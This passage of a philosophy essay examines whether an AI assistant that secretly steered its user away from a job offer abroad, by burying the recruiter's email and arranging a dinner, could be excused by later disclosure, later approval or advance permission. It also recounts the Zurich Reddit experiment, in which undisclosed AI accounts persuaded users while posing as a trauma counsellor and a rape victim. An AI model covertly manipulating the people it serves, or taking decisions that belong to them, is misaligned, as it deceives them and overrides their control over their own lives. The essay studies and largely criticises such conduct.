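Ivanković and Engelen give a partial answer, which is that people don't need to be on guard all the time because they can become alert when something pushes against a strong and settled preference. They draw on Yashar Saghai, who cites psychological evidence that people are likely to notice an anomaly in such cases. This might have protected Mara if she had firmly wanted the job. If she was torn, nothing would have felt wrong about a week that made staying at home look attractive. This alertness would give the least protection to undecided people, who are probably the easiest to steer.

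### Finding out too late

Ivanković and Engelen also distinguish influences that people can notice beforehand from those they notice only after being influenced. A driver who brakes for a pothole painted on the road discovers the trick afterwards and will recognise it next time. That may be good enough for braking, but for weighty decisions, such as buying a house or choosing an education, they think it seems impermissible for someone to fall for such a nudge even once. They allow exceptions when other values clearly outweigh autonomy, as when a painted pothole before a dangerous bend saves lives. Nothing comparable was at stake for Mara, and she is unlikely to get enough job offers from abroad to learn to recognise the steering.

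The defender's best reply is that the assistant would have answered just as fully if Mara had asked before the deadline instead of after it. Bovens requires only that a watchful person could unmask the influence at the time, and Mara could have asked on any evening that week why the dinner was on that date. This reply distinguishes her assistant from one that stays evasive until the deadline has passed. Anyone who holds the second view should insist on this difference, because candour that begins after the choice gives a person no chance to unmask the influence before choosing.

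Even so, Mara needed some reason to ask in time. A public register like the one Ivanković and Engelen propose would help. They want governments to publish their nudges and the goals behind them, so that citizens can look up the ones they would rather avoid. The assistant could keep a similar page listing what it had arranged that week and why. Mara could then check it before answering the recruiter, even if she suspected nothing, and she wouldn't have to read a note on every message. But a defender who accepts this has given up the claim that willingness to own up is enough, since the assistant would now be disclosing its steering before she chose.

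### Easy to resist without being open

One common argument for requiring openness is that people can't easily resist what they can't detect. As De Marco and Douglas set it out, a nudge is permissible only if it is easy to resist, easy to resist only if the person can easily become aware of it, and easy to become aware of only if it is transparent. It would follow that a nudge is permissible only if it is transparent.

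De Marco and Douglas reject the middle step. They imagine Giovanni, a chief executive who has the company cafeteria put expensive, unhealthy snacks at eye level without telling his office staff. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years because he wants an athletic body, looks for something healthier and takes it. He easily resists the nudge without knowing it was there.

Another example, Liliana, addresses the objection that Jacob had nothing to resist because the snacks did not tempt him. Liliana is on a diet and does feel tempted, partly because of where the food is. She reminds herself why she is dieting and leaves the snack behind. She too has resisted without realizing that Giovanni was trying to influence her.

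A critic could insist that you resist a nudge only if you mean to defy it, which you can't do without knowing about it. De Marco and Douglas reply that this would make resistibility matter much less. Suppose a cafeteria puts healthy food at eye level, and a diner barely notices the display and picks the unhealthy snack she would have picked anyway. The critic's definition implausibly implies that if she couldn't easily have found out about the nudge, she couldn't easily have resisted it, and that this would count strongly against the display. They suggest instead that a person resists a nudge if she intentionally does something contrary to what it was meant to make her do.

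If they are right, Mara's ignorance alone doesn't show that the steering was hard to resist. If she had dreamed for years of working abroad, she might have scrolled down to the offer, enjoyed the dinner and taken the job without suspecting anything. An argument for compulsory disclosure would then fail if it relied only on her inability to resist.

Other arguments for disclosure still stand. De Marco and Douglas say they are discussing only reasons based on resistibility, and they do not settle whether openness matters for holding nudgers to account or for respecting autonomy. They suspect that their cases also count against the claim that hidden nudges always reduce autonomy. But the argument that the assistant needed Mara's permission does not depend on that claim, or on how hard the steering was to resist.

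Jacob and Liliana also have an advantage that Mara may lack, because they already know what to aim for and can stick to it whatever Giovanni does with the shelves. Mara was still working out what she wanted, so the assistant's choice of what to show her could affect what she decided. Whether she could easily have resisted depends on how settled her wishes were, which we can't judge from how easy it is to scroll down an inbox.

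De Marco and Douglas also point out that openness can make a nudge harder to resist. If an employer enrols staff in a pension by default and tells them that it did so to increase their savings, some may treat this as a credible recommendation and become less likely to opt out. Similarly, if the assistant had told Mara at the start of the week that it thought she would be happier at home, she might have trusted its judgement and been even more likely to refuse. She would still have had less to complain about, because she would have known that she was weighing advice. So making the steering easier to resist can't be the only reason for telling her about it.

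## Third view: the person's later approval can make the steering right

Suppose Mara hears the assistant's full account, thinks it over, and tells it that she doesn't mind and is glad she stayed. On the third view, her approval can make the steering right. The first two views rule this out because both judge the steering as it stood before she asked. The third view is attractive mainly because it seems to leave the final judgment to Mara, and the usual complaint about paternalism is that someone else makes that judgment.

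### The paternalist's case

A paternalist would say that the steering was for Mara's own good. She was about to move abroad for a job that would have made her unhappy. The assistant saw this before she did, and she will be glad of its help once she sees it too.

Some paternalists think the steering can be right even if Mara never approves of it. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* concludes that nobody has made a successful case against hard paternalism, which means overriding the choices of people who can judge for themselves. If that is right, Mara's approval is at most evidence that the assistant judged correctly.

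Approval is also unnecessary in the easiest cases of soft paternalism, where the person can't judge well at the time. John Stuart Mill's example is a man about to step onto a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, pulling him back is justified even if he condemns it afterwards, as long as nobody knew he would. Once he has objected, it would be wrong to stop him again.

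Later approval therefore matters most when a person is able and entitled to judge. Mara was both. She had read the offer and knew the deadline, and at worst she was wrong about how she would feel abroad.

The idea that a person's later approval can justify interference goes back to Gerald Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism*. He called it "future-oriented consent" and applied it only to children. A parent who restricts a child is betting that the child will one day see that the restriction was wise.

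Dworkin was more careful about adults. He warned against claiming that forcing people to do what they would do if fully rational doesn't really oppose their will. He asked instead which protections rational people would accept in advance, as insurance against their own ignorance and weakness. They would have most reason to accept protection from decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and hard to reverse. They would also put a heavy burden of proof on whoever interferes, and insist on the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive or inconvenient.

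Dworkin had legislation in mind, but the assistant does badly by these standards. It could have told Mara that it expected her to be unhappy, without restricting her at all. Refusing the job was also harder to reverse than taking it. She could have resigned and come home, but once she refused, the firm hired someone else.

Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, went further and based the justification of paternalism in general on the person's actual consent. The central part of her condition, as quoted in Van De Veer's *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (1979), is that the person must explicitly consent before or after the interference, or be disposed afterward to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. The last option would help justify the assistant's steering in "never told", because Mara might be disposed to consent without ever hearing the facts. Carter was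 writing about coercion, and the assistant coerced nobody, but if later consent can justify coercion, it can presumably justify something milder.

### From consent before to consent after

Critics attacked Carter's proposal, and most philosophers gave up the idea. Chwang (2009) tried to revive it in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* with roughly the following argument.

1. Consent given beforehand can make an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong.
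2. It does this through an attitude of not minding, in which the person gives up her right to complain about the act or demand compensation for it.
3. A person can take the same attitude after the act.
4. The objections to letting the later attitude count apply equally to the earlier one.
5. So consent given afterwards can also make an act permissible.

Almost everyone accepts the first premise. With the second, Chwang corrects earlier defenders, who had linked later consent to welcoming or approving of what happened. He points out that you can consent to something you don't want, as when you agree to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant but would rather go to your own. You can also be glad of something without consenting to it. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, without either of you knowing that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside. You are glad the bag is gone,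 but you can still make him pay for it.

When Mara says "I'm glad I stayed", she may still think the AI had no business arranging it. On the third view, her approval can make the steering right only if she says she doesn't mind having been steered, whether or not she likes the result.

Chwang defends the fourth premise by arguing that each objection to later approval also applies to prior agreement. People view both the past and the future too fondly, and they change their minds both before and after an act. A cult could brainwash someone into agreeing beforehand to what it does to her, as well as into approving of it afterward.

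Another objection is that later consent depends on luck, since lightning might strike the person before she can give it. Chwang replies that prior consent can depend on luck too, as when someone tricks a surgeon into believing that a patient has agreed to an operation. Luck affects both kinds of consent if we judge acts by the actual facts, and neither if we judge them by what the agent could reasonably expect.

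Both ways of judging raise a problem in the assistant's case. If rightness depends on what actually happens, the steering is right only if Mara comes not to mind it. In "never told" she has no attitude to the steering, and Chwang says that having no attitude is different from not minding. So the same actions by the assistant would be right if she got curious and approved, but wrong if she never asked.

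If reasonable expectations decide, the two variants get the same verdict, but Mara's actual approval makes no difference. Chwang accepts that the authority then comes from the justified expectation of consent, not from the consent itself. The steering would have been just as permissible if Mara had been furious, as long as the assistant had good reason to expect her approval. Mara would therefore no longer have the final say, which is what made the view attractive.

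### People whom nobody can ask

Chwang hopes that later consent could justify medical research in emergencies. Doctors testing a treatment for cardiac arrest may have only minutes to begin. The patient is unconscious, and the doctors often can't reach a relative in time. They can't ask for consent in advance either, because they don't know who will have a cardiac arrest.

Under deferred consent, researchers enrol such a patient in a study that an ethics committee has already approved, and begin treatment. They then ask the patient or a relative for consent as soon as either can answer. A refusal can't undo the first dose, but it takes the patient out of the rest of the study and may also keep her data out of the results.

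If later consent works as Chwang thinks, it could justify the first dose without any appeal to paternalism or to guesses about what the patient would have said. But some patients die before they can answer, and others refuse. The doctors treated every patient on the same evidence and for the same reasons: they couldn't ask, the risks were reasonable, and the research was worth doing. It would be strange if they had wronged only the patients who died or refused. It seems more natural to say that the emergency justified the first dose, and that asking later gives patients control over what happens after it.

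Nothing comparable stopped the assistant from asking Mara. She was awake, competent, and in touch with it every day, and it had time before the deadline to arrange a dinner. The only obstacle was that asking might have spoiled the effect.

That can be a good reason for secrecy. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) mentions a surprise party for John's fortieth birthday. His friends can't ask whether he wants one without ruining it, and if he enjoys it, few people would think they had wronged him. But the surprise is part of what John enjoys, whereas secrecy did nothing for Mara. If she is happier at home, she could have been just as happy there had she heard the assistant's view and then refused the job, so asking her would only have given her the chance to say no.

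### Being glad of a wrong

Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, describes a patient who needs surgery on a broken nose. The surgeon offers to do cosmetic work at the same time, and the patient clearly refuses. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether patients will like their results, does it anyway. The patient wakes up, loves his new nose, and says he would have agreed if he had known how it would look. Sun thinks the surgeon has still seriously wronged him.

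In a second version, the patient is upset, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. Sun argues that Chwang's view implies the surgeon did nothing wrong, which she finds implausible. This version is the better test of Chwang's argument because it leaves out gratitude and keeps only the attitude he says matters.

Chwang could reply that the patient had refused. He already allows that a refusal at the time can outweigh earlier or later consent, but he treats this as a special rule for sex, where he thinks it explains why later consent doesn't help. The rule seems to apply much more widely. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) imagines Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and asks a friend to pierce his ear. On the day, Alfred loses his nerve and says no. The friend knows that Alfred always regains his nerve later and will say the piercing would have been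 fine. Piercing his ear that day would still be wrong.

Unlike Alfred, Mara never refused, because the assistant gave her no chance to. If later approval can make the steering right only when the person didn't refuse at the time, then the rule gives anyone who expects a refusal a reason not to ask, which a rule about consent shouldn't do.

Sun limits her argument to serious interventions on the body and thinks different norms may govern property. A decision about where to live and work is neither a bodily intervention nor a matter of property. But the surgeon wronged the patient by making a decision that was the patient's to make, and that objection doesn't depend on the decision being about the body.

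Dougherty explains why present refusals take priority over future consent by asking which rule would serve people best. Relying on future consent would lead to many mistakes because the future is hard to predict, whereas you can usually find out whether someone consents now by asking her. An AI assistant might predict Mara's reactions better than a friend could, but even excellent prediction didn't justify what the surgeon did in Sun's example. And the more certain the assistant is that Mara would agree, the less it risks by asking her.

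Later approval therefore has a smaller role, close to the forgiveness Gunderson takes it to be. If Mara truly doesn't mind, she gives up her complaint, and nobody else should press it on her behalf. But Chwang's second premise equates giving up a complaint with giving permission, and Mara can no longer give permission after the act.

### What she would have said

Carter's clause about being disposed to consent and Chwang's appeal to justified expectations both rely on what Mara would say. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. It differs from actual later approval because nobody has to give it.

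Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out two reasons to doubt that hypothetical consent matters. First, a person has to actually use her power to give permission, and the fact that she would have used it seems no more helpful than imaginary water is to someone thirsty. Second, hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the person's reasons for consenting. If a patient would have agreed to a blood transfusion because she wants to live, her wish to live already seems reason enough to give her the transfusion.

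Enoch nevertheless thinks that it sometimes matters. He compares three unconscious patients who need a blood transfusion. The first would have agreed to it. The second, a Christian Scientist, would have refused because of her faith. The third would have refused because he is terrified of needles, a fear he may want to be rid of. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the first and third patients, but sees a real objection to treating the second, because her refusal would have come from a commitment central to her life.

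Enoch rejects explaining the difference by how the patients will feel when they wake up. Even if the Christian Scientist turned out to be perfectly happy about the transfusion, there would still have been a stronger objection to giving it to her than to giving it to the man who fears needles. This is a problem for the third view, which depends on her later happiness, or something like it, removing the objection.

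Enoch explains this by distinguishing two things we value as autonomy. "Nonalienation" is living in line with your own deep commitments, and "sovereignty" is having the final say over what is yours to decide. Hypothetical consent can address concerns about nonalienation, because it can show that treating someone in a certain way fits her commitments, but it can't address concerns about sovereignty. If a daughter worried about her father's health won't pass him the salt after he insists, she threatens none of his deep commitments, but she takes over a decision that was his.

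Mara has both interests. If staying near her sister is central to how she sees herself, the steering fitted her commitments and was less bad. It was worse if she has wanted to live abroad since she was a child, because it then went against a deep commitment. Enoch says something similar about secrecy, since hiding a transfusion from the man who fears needles seems much less troubling than hiding one from the Christian Scientist.

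Neither possibility gives her back the final say. This matters less for an unconscious patient, who can't make the decision, than for Mara, who could have. Enoch mentions a case from Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Mara might likewise have welcomed a dinner and a frank conversation about her sister, but still resent what the assistant did.

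### "You'll be glad I did it"

The assistant had to act before it knew whether Mara would approve, so it could rely only on a prediction. Howard examines this kind of reasoning in parents who make decisions for young children.

In her most vivid example, an old clown from the Fratellini family told French television viewers that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father correctly predicted that his son would be grateful, he shouldn't have done it.

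One repair is to count only gladness that is reasonable and well informed. We should also separate being glad of a result from endorsing the decision behind it. If a parent gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child may be happy to have the money and still think the parent was wrong to gamble it.

Howard argues that these repairs are not enough, because they cover only one of the possible futures. On her view, a prediction can justify a decision if the person would reasonably be glad that we made it and would reasonably have regretted it if we hadn't. Howard applies this to a mother deciding whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants, devices that help a deaf person perceive sound. The child may grow up reasonably glad of either decision, in which case the mother has to decide on grounds other than his future gladness.

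Mara's case may well be like this. If she stays, she sees her sister through the illness, gets closer to her old friend, and is glad she stayed. If she goes, she makes new friends, grows into the job, and is glad she went. In that case, even a correct prediction that she will be glad to have stayed would be no reason to steer her. The assistant would need evidence that she would have regretted going.

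Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, doubts that anyone can have such evidence about choices that change the person who makes them. In one example, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid city job to become a teacher, and his best friend Shireen is thinking of stopping him. Neither can know beforehand what teaching will be like for him, and it is unclear whether Shireen should go by his present interests or by those he would have afterwards. Akhlaghi concludes that people have a right to discover through their own choices who they will become. This right protects against manipulation, among other things, and only strong reasons, such as preventing killings or gratuitous harm, can outweigh it.

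This seems too pessimistic about what we can know. Thousands of people have moved abroad for work, and we can learn something from their reports about how such moves tend to go. Howard lets parents rely on such testimony. But the testimony supports advising Mara more readily than secretly steering her, because she can judge better than the assistant which of those people she resembles.

Howard's parents also have an authority that the assistant lacks. Someone has to decide for a baby, whereas Mara could decide for herself. So even if the prediction passed Howard's test, the assistant would still need to explain why the decision was its to make.

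### Approval that the steering produced

Howard also discusses John Rawls's example of a psychiatrist whose treatment changes a patient's philosophical beliefs. Afterwards, the patient sincerely endorses both her new beliefs and the treatment. Rawls thought her endorsement irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist was justified. If the psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, the justification is circular, because the treatment is what will make her glad.

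Suppose Mara asks about that week after five years instead of two weeks. She has spent the time near her sister, and family now matters more to her than it did. She hears the full account and says the steering was the best thing anyone ever did for her. She is sincere, but she is judging the steering by values she developed in the life it led to. If she had gone abroad, she might have valued her independence more and been appalled to learn that her assistant had tried to keep her at home. By steering her, the assistant helped determine whether she would later approve of what it did.

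Howard thinks Rawls dismisses such approval too quickly. All our values have causes, and parents shape their children's values. A child who comes to love music because of compulsory piano lessons can have good reasons for being glad of them. Whether the approval justifies the steering depends on how it came about. Approval that the psychiatrist implanted justifies nothing, but the patient might have developed new values over time that she can defend independently. Chwang also excludes approval that bypasses a person's reasoning, but he doesn't say exactly which causes are acceptable.

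Mara's approval after five years could pass that test, since she may have excellent reasons for valuing the life she has. But those reasons show that the life is good, not that the assistant was entitled to choose it for her.

Another explanation for her approval would discredit it. People sometimes unconsciously adjust their preferences to fit the options they have left. Howard, following the political theorist Jon Elster, calls these adaptive preferences and thinks the clown's gratitude may be an example. The firm has hired someone else, so Mara would find it comforting to decide she never really wanted the job. Mara and the assistant may both be unable to tell this apart from real approval.

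Waiting doesn't solve the problem. After two weeks, her values have hardly changed, but she knows little about how staying will turn out, and she has a recent disappointment to explain away. After five years, she knows much more about her life at home, but living it has changed what she cares about.

The comparison in Chwang's fourth premise fails here. Other pressures can distort consent given before an act, but the act itself can't have caused that consent because it hasn't happened yet. Later approval can result from the steering it is supposed to justify, and this risk is greatest when the steering has changed the person's life the most.

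The assistant may also influence her approval more directly. It writes the account of that week, and it still prepares the summary she reads every morning. If it puts good news about her sister just above the explanation, it is steering her again.

### What approval would need in order to count

The objections so far suggest three conditions. Mara would need a full account, her approval would have to rest on values that the steering didn't form, and her refusal would have to change something.

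The demand for a full account is easy to defend, because informed consent already requires people to understand what they are permitting. Chwang also says that a person's attitude should perhaps count for more at a time when she is better informed. The assistant would have to tell Mara what it arranged, why, and what it thought she would have done otherwise. She can be informed enough to approve even though she will never know how the job would have gone, just as patients can consent to an operation without knowing how they would fare without it.

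The condition about values is too strict. If the dinner reminded Mara how much she loved her friend, that may be a good reason to be glad she stayed, even though the assistant arranged the dinner. It is more reasonable to require that she can approve by standards she already held before that week, or for reasons that would still persuade her if things had gone the other way. She could check this against what she wrote or told people before the offer came.

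It would also help to ask her whether the assistant may do the same thing next time. If she says, "I'm glad I stayed, but never do that again," she likes the result but objects to the steering. People who learn that someone nudged them may keep the choice they made, but that doesn't show they accept the nudge.

Chwang would probably resist the condition about refusal, since it is possible for a person not to mind something she has no power to change. But on his own account, consenting means giving up a right to complain or demand compensation, and giving up that right means little if complaining would achieve nothing. At a minimum, then, Mara's refusal would have to disadvantage the assistant or its maker in some way, or stop the assistant from steering her again. Otherwise, the assistant could ignore her refusal but still use her approval to justify what it did.

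A stronger version of this condition would require that she can still reverse the result. In "told next day", she can ask the recruiter to reopen the offer. If she knows everything and decides not to, she is home by her own choice from then on, and the assistant may help her settle back in. This is ordinary consent to what happens next. It gives her back control over her future, but it doesn't mean the assistant had her permission the day before.

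## Fourth view: general permission beforehand and a full account afterwards are enough

When Mara set up the assistant, months before any recruiter wrote to her, it could have asked for permission to sometimes influence her decisions without telling her at the time, if it promised to explain everything afterwards. On the fourth view, the steering is acceptable if she agrees and the assistant keeps its promise. Her permission comes before the act, so it avoids the main objection to later approval. It also needn't spoil the effect, because she doesn't know when the assistant will try to influence her or on which decision.

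People often make arrangements like this. Guests at a murder-mystery weekend agree to let the hosts lie to them, and a runner may let her coach hide how many laps are left. The most developed version comes from psychology. Researchers have misled volunteers for decades and told them the truth later, and they have rules about when this is allowed and what they owe the volunteers.

### What the research rules require

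Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's code, quoted in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* (Miller, Wendler and Swartzman, 2005), allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no honest method would be feasible. They may not deceive people about research they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. Afterwards they must explain the deception, which is the core of what researchers call debriefing. Standard 8.08 adds that they should promptly offer participants information about the study's nature, results and conclusions, correct any misconceptions they know of, and try to limit any harm they discover they have done.

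The Common Rule, set out in eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, governs research that US federal agencies conduct or support. It normally requires informed consent and approval by an institutional review board, a committee that checks a study before it begins. Researchers who want to mislead people have two options under the rule.

One route is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" on adults. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The other route is a waiver from a board, which lets researchers go ahead without informed consent.

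| | APA standards 8.07 and 8.08 | Common Rule exemption, 46.104(d)(3) | Common Rule waiver, 46.116(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people agree to beforehand | Usually to take part, but not to being misled | To take part, knowing that they will be unaware of the study's nature or purposes, or misled about them | Possibly nothing |
| What someone must check | That the study's value justifies deception and no honest method is feasible | That the intervention is benign; a board may also have to check privacy | A board must find that the risk is minimal, that the study is impracticable without the waiver, and that the waiver won't harm people's rights or welfare |
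| When the explanation is due | As early as feasible, and by the end of data collection at the latest | The exemption sets no date | After participation, "whenever appropriate" |
| What people may withdraw | Their data | The exemption doesn't say | The waiver doesn't say |

Mara's week would not qualify under either American route. Losing a job abroad can have a lasting bad effect, so the steering was not benign in the sense the exemption requires, and she hadn't agreed to anything like it. The waiver wouldn't apply either, because the assistant could easily have asked her. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, explains the exemption in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017). It argues that a review board would add little protection because the risk is low and people have agreed in advance. The exemption depends on both reasons, so a defender of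 the assistant can't rely on advance agreement alone.

The rules also make the researcher responsible for explaining. A psychologist who debriefed only the participants who asked would break the code. So the fourth view supports something closer to "told next day", with general permission added. It doesn't support "told on asking", even if Mara gave that permission at set-up.

### Why debriefing alone is not enough

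Um (2024), in *Honesty in Human Subject Research*, lists four purposes that other writers have given for debriefing: to correct false beliefs, to relieve distress, to justify the deception to the people deceived, and to let them withdraw their data. Whether debriefing removes the effects of deception is a separate, factual question. Um objects that debriefing comes too late, because even after a perfect one, a participant can no longer decline to take part. Gunderson makes a similar objection to later consent.

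Miller and colleagues agree. They compare debriefing to compensating a victim of negligence, which helps her but doesn't cancel the infringement of her rights.

The right to withdraw data looks more promising because it gives the participant some control. The APA code has a similar rule for recordings. Psychologists normally need permission before they record someone, but if the study involves deception, standard 8.03 lets them ask during debriefing for permission to use the recording. This later consent matters because a participant who refuses keeps the recording out of the study.

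Mara has nothing equivalent to withdraw. In most experiments, the researcher gains data, and the participant's choices in the laboratory have no further consequences for her. Mara would want to take back her refusal of the job, and two weeks later she can't. For an assistant, then, the counterpart of debriefing "as early as feasible" would have to be an explanation given while the person can still change her decision.

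### Agreeing in advance to be misled

David Wendler and Franklin Miller proposed "authorized deception", in which researchers tell people before they agree to join that the study will mislead them, but not how. Miller and colleagues suggest telling participants in the consent form that the investigators "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study" and need to do so for valid results. Participants would also read that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, and that someone will explain the misdescribed parts at the end.

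A participant who signs this kind of consent form knows less than she would under ordinary informed consent, but she knows that something is being withheld and can choose not to take part. The committee's assurance matters because she can't check for herself whether the undisclosed part is dangerous.

Researchers use this method in experiments. In *Mental Training for Better Achievement*, an experiment at the University of Tübingen, researchers told some people who received real mental training that they were in the control group, and told some people in the control group that they were receiving real training. All of them had agreed that they might be given incomplete information, and the researchers debriefed them afterwards.

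The warning may make people suspicious and ruin the results. Miller and colleagues describe a test by Holmes and Bennett, who told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks that never came. Students who had first been told that psychologists occasionally use deception were just as anxious as the others, by their own account and by their pulse and breathing. But telling people that a few experiments involve deception is a much weaker warning than telling them that this one will, so the result doesn't show that full authorization is harmless to a study.

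*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* raises other practical problems. Participants would try to guess which part was false, and knowing about the deception might make some of them anxious. It is also hard to judge which risks matter to a person without discussing the details with her, because people differ in their ethical, religious and personal concerns. This last problem is serious for Mara, because the assistant may think steering her about a job is no more objectionable than steering her towards an earlier bedtime, and she may strongly disagree.

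Wendler and Miller try to deal with this by adding a limit, which Um quotes, that researchers should not deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to take part. Um points out that researchers have to predict what would affect it, and can be wrong about a particular person. If she says she would never have joined had she known, researchers can't answer her objection by saying that most people wouldn't have minded.

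The limit makes general permission much less useful to the assistant. If Mara would have refused at set-up had the assistant mentioned hiding job offers, her general permission doesn't cover hiding one. If she would have agreed, the assistant loses little by mentioning job offers then, since that doesn't tell her when one will arrive or what the assistant will do about it.

In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, Clarke argues that deception is incompatible with informed consent, and proposes "indirect consent" as another way for some participants to choose autonomously to take part. In that spirit, Mara could name a friend whom the assistant must consult before it steers her. The friend could hear the whole plan and veto it, and Mara would still not know about it. This would be a real check, but many people would rather hear about the plan themselves than have a friend and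 an AI discuss it without their knowledge.

### What Mara would have to agree to

Most people who install an assistant accept terms that mention "personalising your experience" or something similar. That can't be enough permission, because nobody reading that phrase would expect the assistant to book a dinner to keep her from rereading a job offer.

A more honest request might read: "I may arrange your mail, diary and summaries to influence your decisions about spending and exercise. I won't tell you at the time, but I will tell you everything within a day. You can end this whenever you like." This request specifies the means, the kinds of decision and the deadline for the explanation, and omits only the particular occasions on which the AI will try to influence the person.

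The Common Rule has a comparable form of general permission, called broad consent. Researchers can use it only to store and reuse people's information and tissue samples, not to do anything new to the people themselves. They must describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow. If they won't describe each study to participants, they must also warn participants that they might have refused some of the studies.

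An assistant could give the same warning: "I may do things under this permission that you would have refused if I had asked." Some people would still agree, perhaps because the stakes are small or they enjoy surprises. But the warning sounds reasonable for shopping and alarming for career decisions, and that difference is a good guide to what the permission should cover.

Mara must also be able to revoke the permission. Research participants can normally stop at any time without penalty, so she should be able to end the arrangement without the assistant becoming worse at other tasks, such as booking trains. Nor may the assistant use the permission to discourage her from revoking it. If it moved the off switch to the bottom of a menu, or reminded her of its past successes whenever she seemed annoyed, it would be steering her decision about whether to allow steering, which no consent given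 at set-up could sensibly cover.

Mara, by contrast, asks for the steering herself. She is saving for a flat and knows that she buys things when she is tired, so she tells the assistant to hold back emails from shops in the evening and not to tell her which ones. This resembles Homer's story of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas until the ship had passed. He chose the aim and the method, and he knew roughly how long the restraint would last.

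This is the strongest case for the fourth view. The assistant keeps only details secret, and it is helping Mara with a goal she set. In Dworkin's terms, it corrects her means, not her ends, and since she asked for the help, this is hardly paternalism.

The difficulty comes when she changes her mind and one evening asks to see the emails. She had wanted the assistant to resist exactly this request, but Dougherty's case of the earring suggests that her present refusal should override her earlier permission. She could reduce the conflict by asking in advance for a delay, so that a change takes effect the next morning. Waiting a night would matter little if the emails were about shoes, but it would be unacceptable if one were a job offer that expired at midnight.

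Suppose instead that Mara had said in January, "My sister is ill. Don't let me drift into a job far away from her." The assistant would have a much better defense. Leading the summary with her sister's health is close to what she asked for. Burying the recruiter's message still isn't, because she never asked the assistant to make the alternative easy to overlook. Her sister may have recovered by the summer, or Mara may see the move differently now. The assistant can ask whether she still means it, and a person who asked for help with a goal has little reason to resent that question.

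### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In the winter of 2024–25, a team at the University of Zurich showed what can happen when researchers explain a study afterwards without getting permission first. They worked on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

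The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the design. Semi-automated accounts replied to 1,061 posts over four months without revealing that an AI had written the replies. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the AI saw only the post. In the personalised condition, a second AI first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, chose one through a knockout tournament judged by an AI, and published it after an average delay of about 15 minutes.

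The team analysed 478 posts after excluding those that had since disappeared. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-trained ones 9%, compared with 3% for human commenters. Personal profiling therefore made almost no difference, although it was among the things that most angered people. The exact rates should be treated with caution because the team excluded more than half the posts. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas.

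Some of the persuasion relied on lies about who was speaking. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (*How Far Did They Go?*, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release, and found that 43% included a claim to some personal, professional or social identity. A person who awarded a delta to the supposed counsellor was wrong about who had written the argument and what experience it came from.

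The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. CMV Mod Team (2025) reproduced the researchers' notice in *META*. In it, the researchers apologised and admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that people on the forum ask for arguments against their views, that a researcher had checked every comment for harm, that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rule.

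The first of these arguments appeals to a kind of general permission. The posters had invited strangers to change their minds, so nobody forced an argument on them. But they had invited people, under rules that banned undisclosed AI, and they hadn't agreed to be profiled or to have someone invent a trauma to persuade them. Mara's permission to sort her mail likewise didn't cover covertly steering her choices.

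The argument from feasibility is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers could have asked the moderators without alerting the users. The moderators say they would have refused, which explains why someone might prefer not to ask but doesn't excuse failing to ask. They also told Retraction Watch that they happily help researchers who approach them first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

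Other studies of AI persuasion got at least some agreement in advance. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) warned participants that information in the study might be inaccurate, and corrected the false claims before they left. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) told people that it would not describe every detail up front, and later revealed the AI's hidden incentive. Even *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, disclosed at the start that participants might see persuasive information. The Zurich team could fairly reply that volunteers behave differently when they know they are in a study, but the research rules already assume that asking for consent has drawbacks.

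The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to advise against publication, apologise publicly, review how it had approved the study, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. They also objected that the team had switched from the "values based arguments" in its application to personalised ones without going back to the ethics commission. The team had relied on a provision for group applications, which lets researchers apply before settling the details of each study.

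According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the commission had told the team beforehand that the study was "exceptionally challenging", that participants should know as much as possible, and that the research should comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the team didn't follow it.

At first the university defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities beforehand. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologized more fully, decided not to publish, and said that they had permanently stopped using the data.

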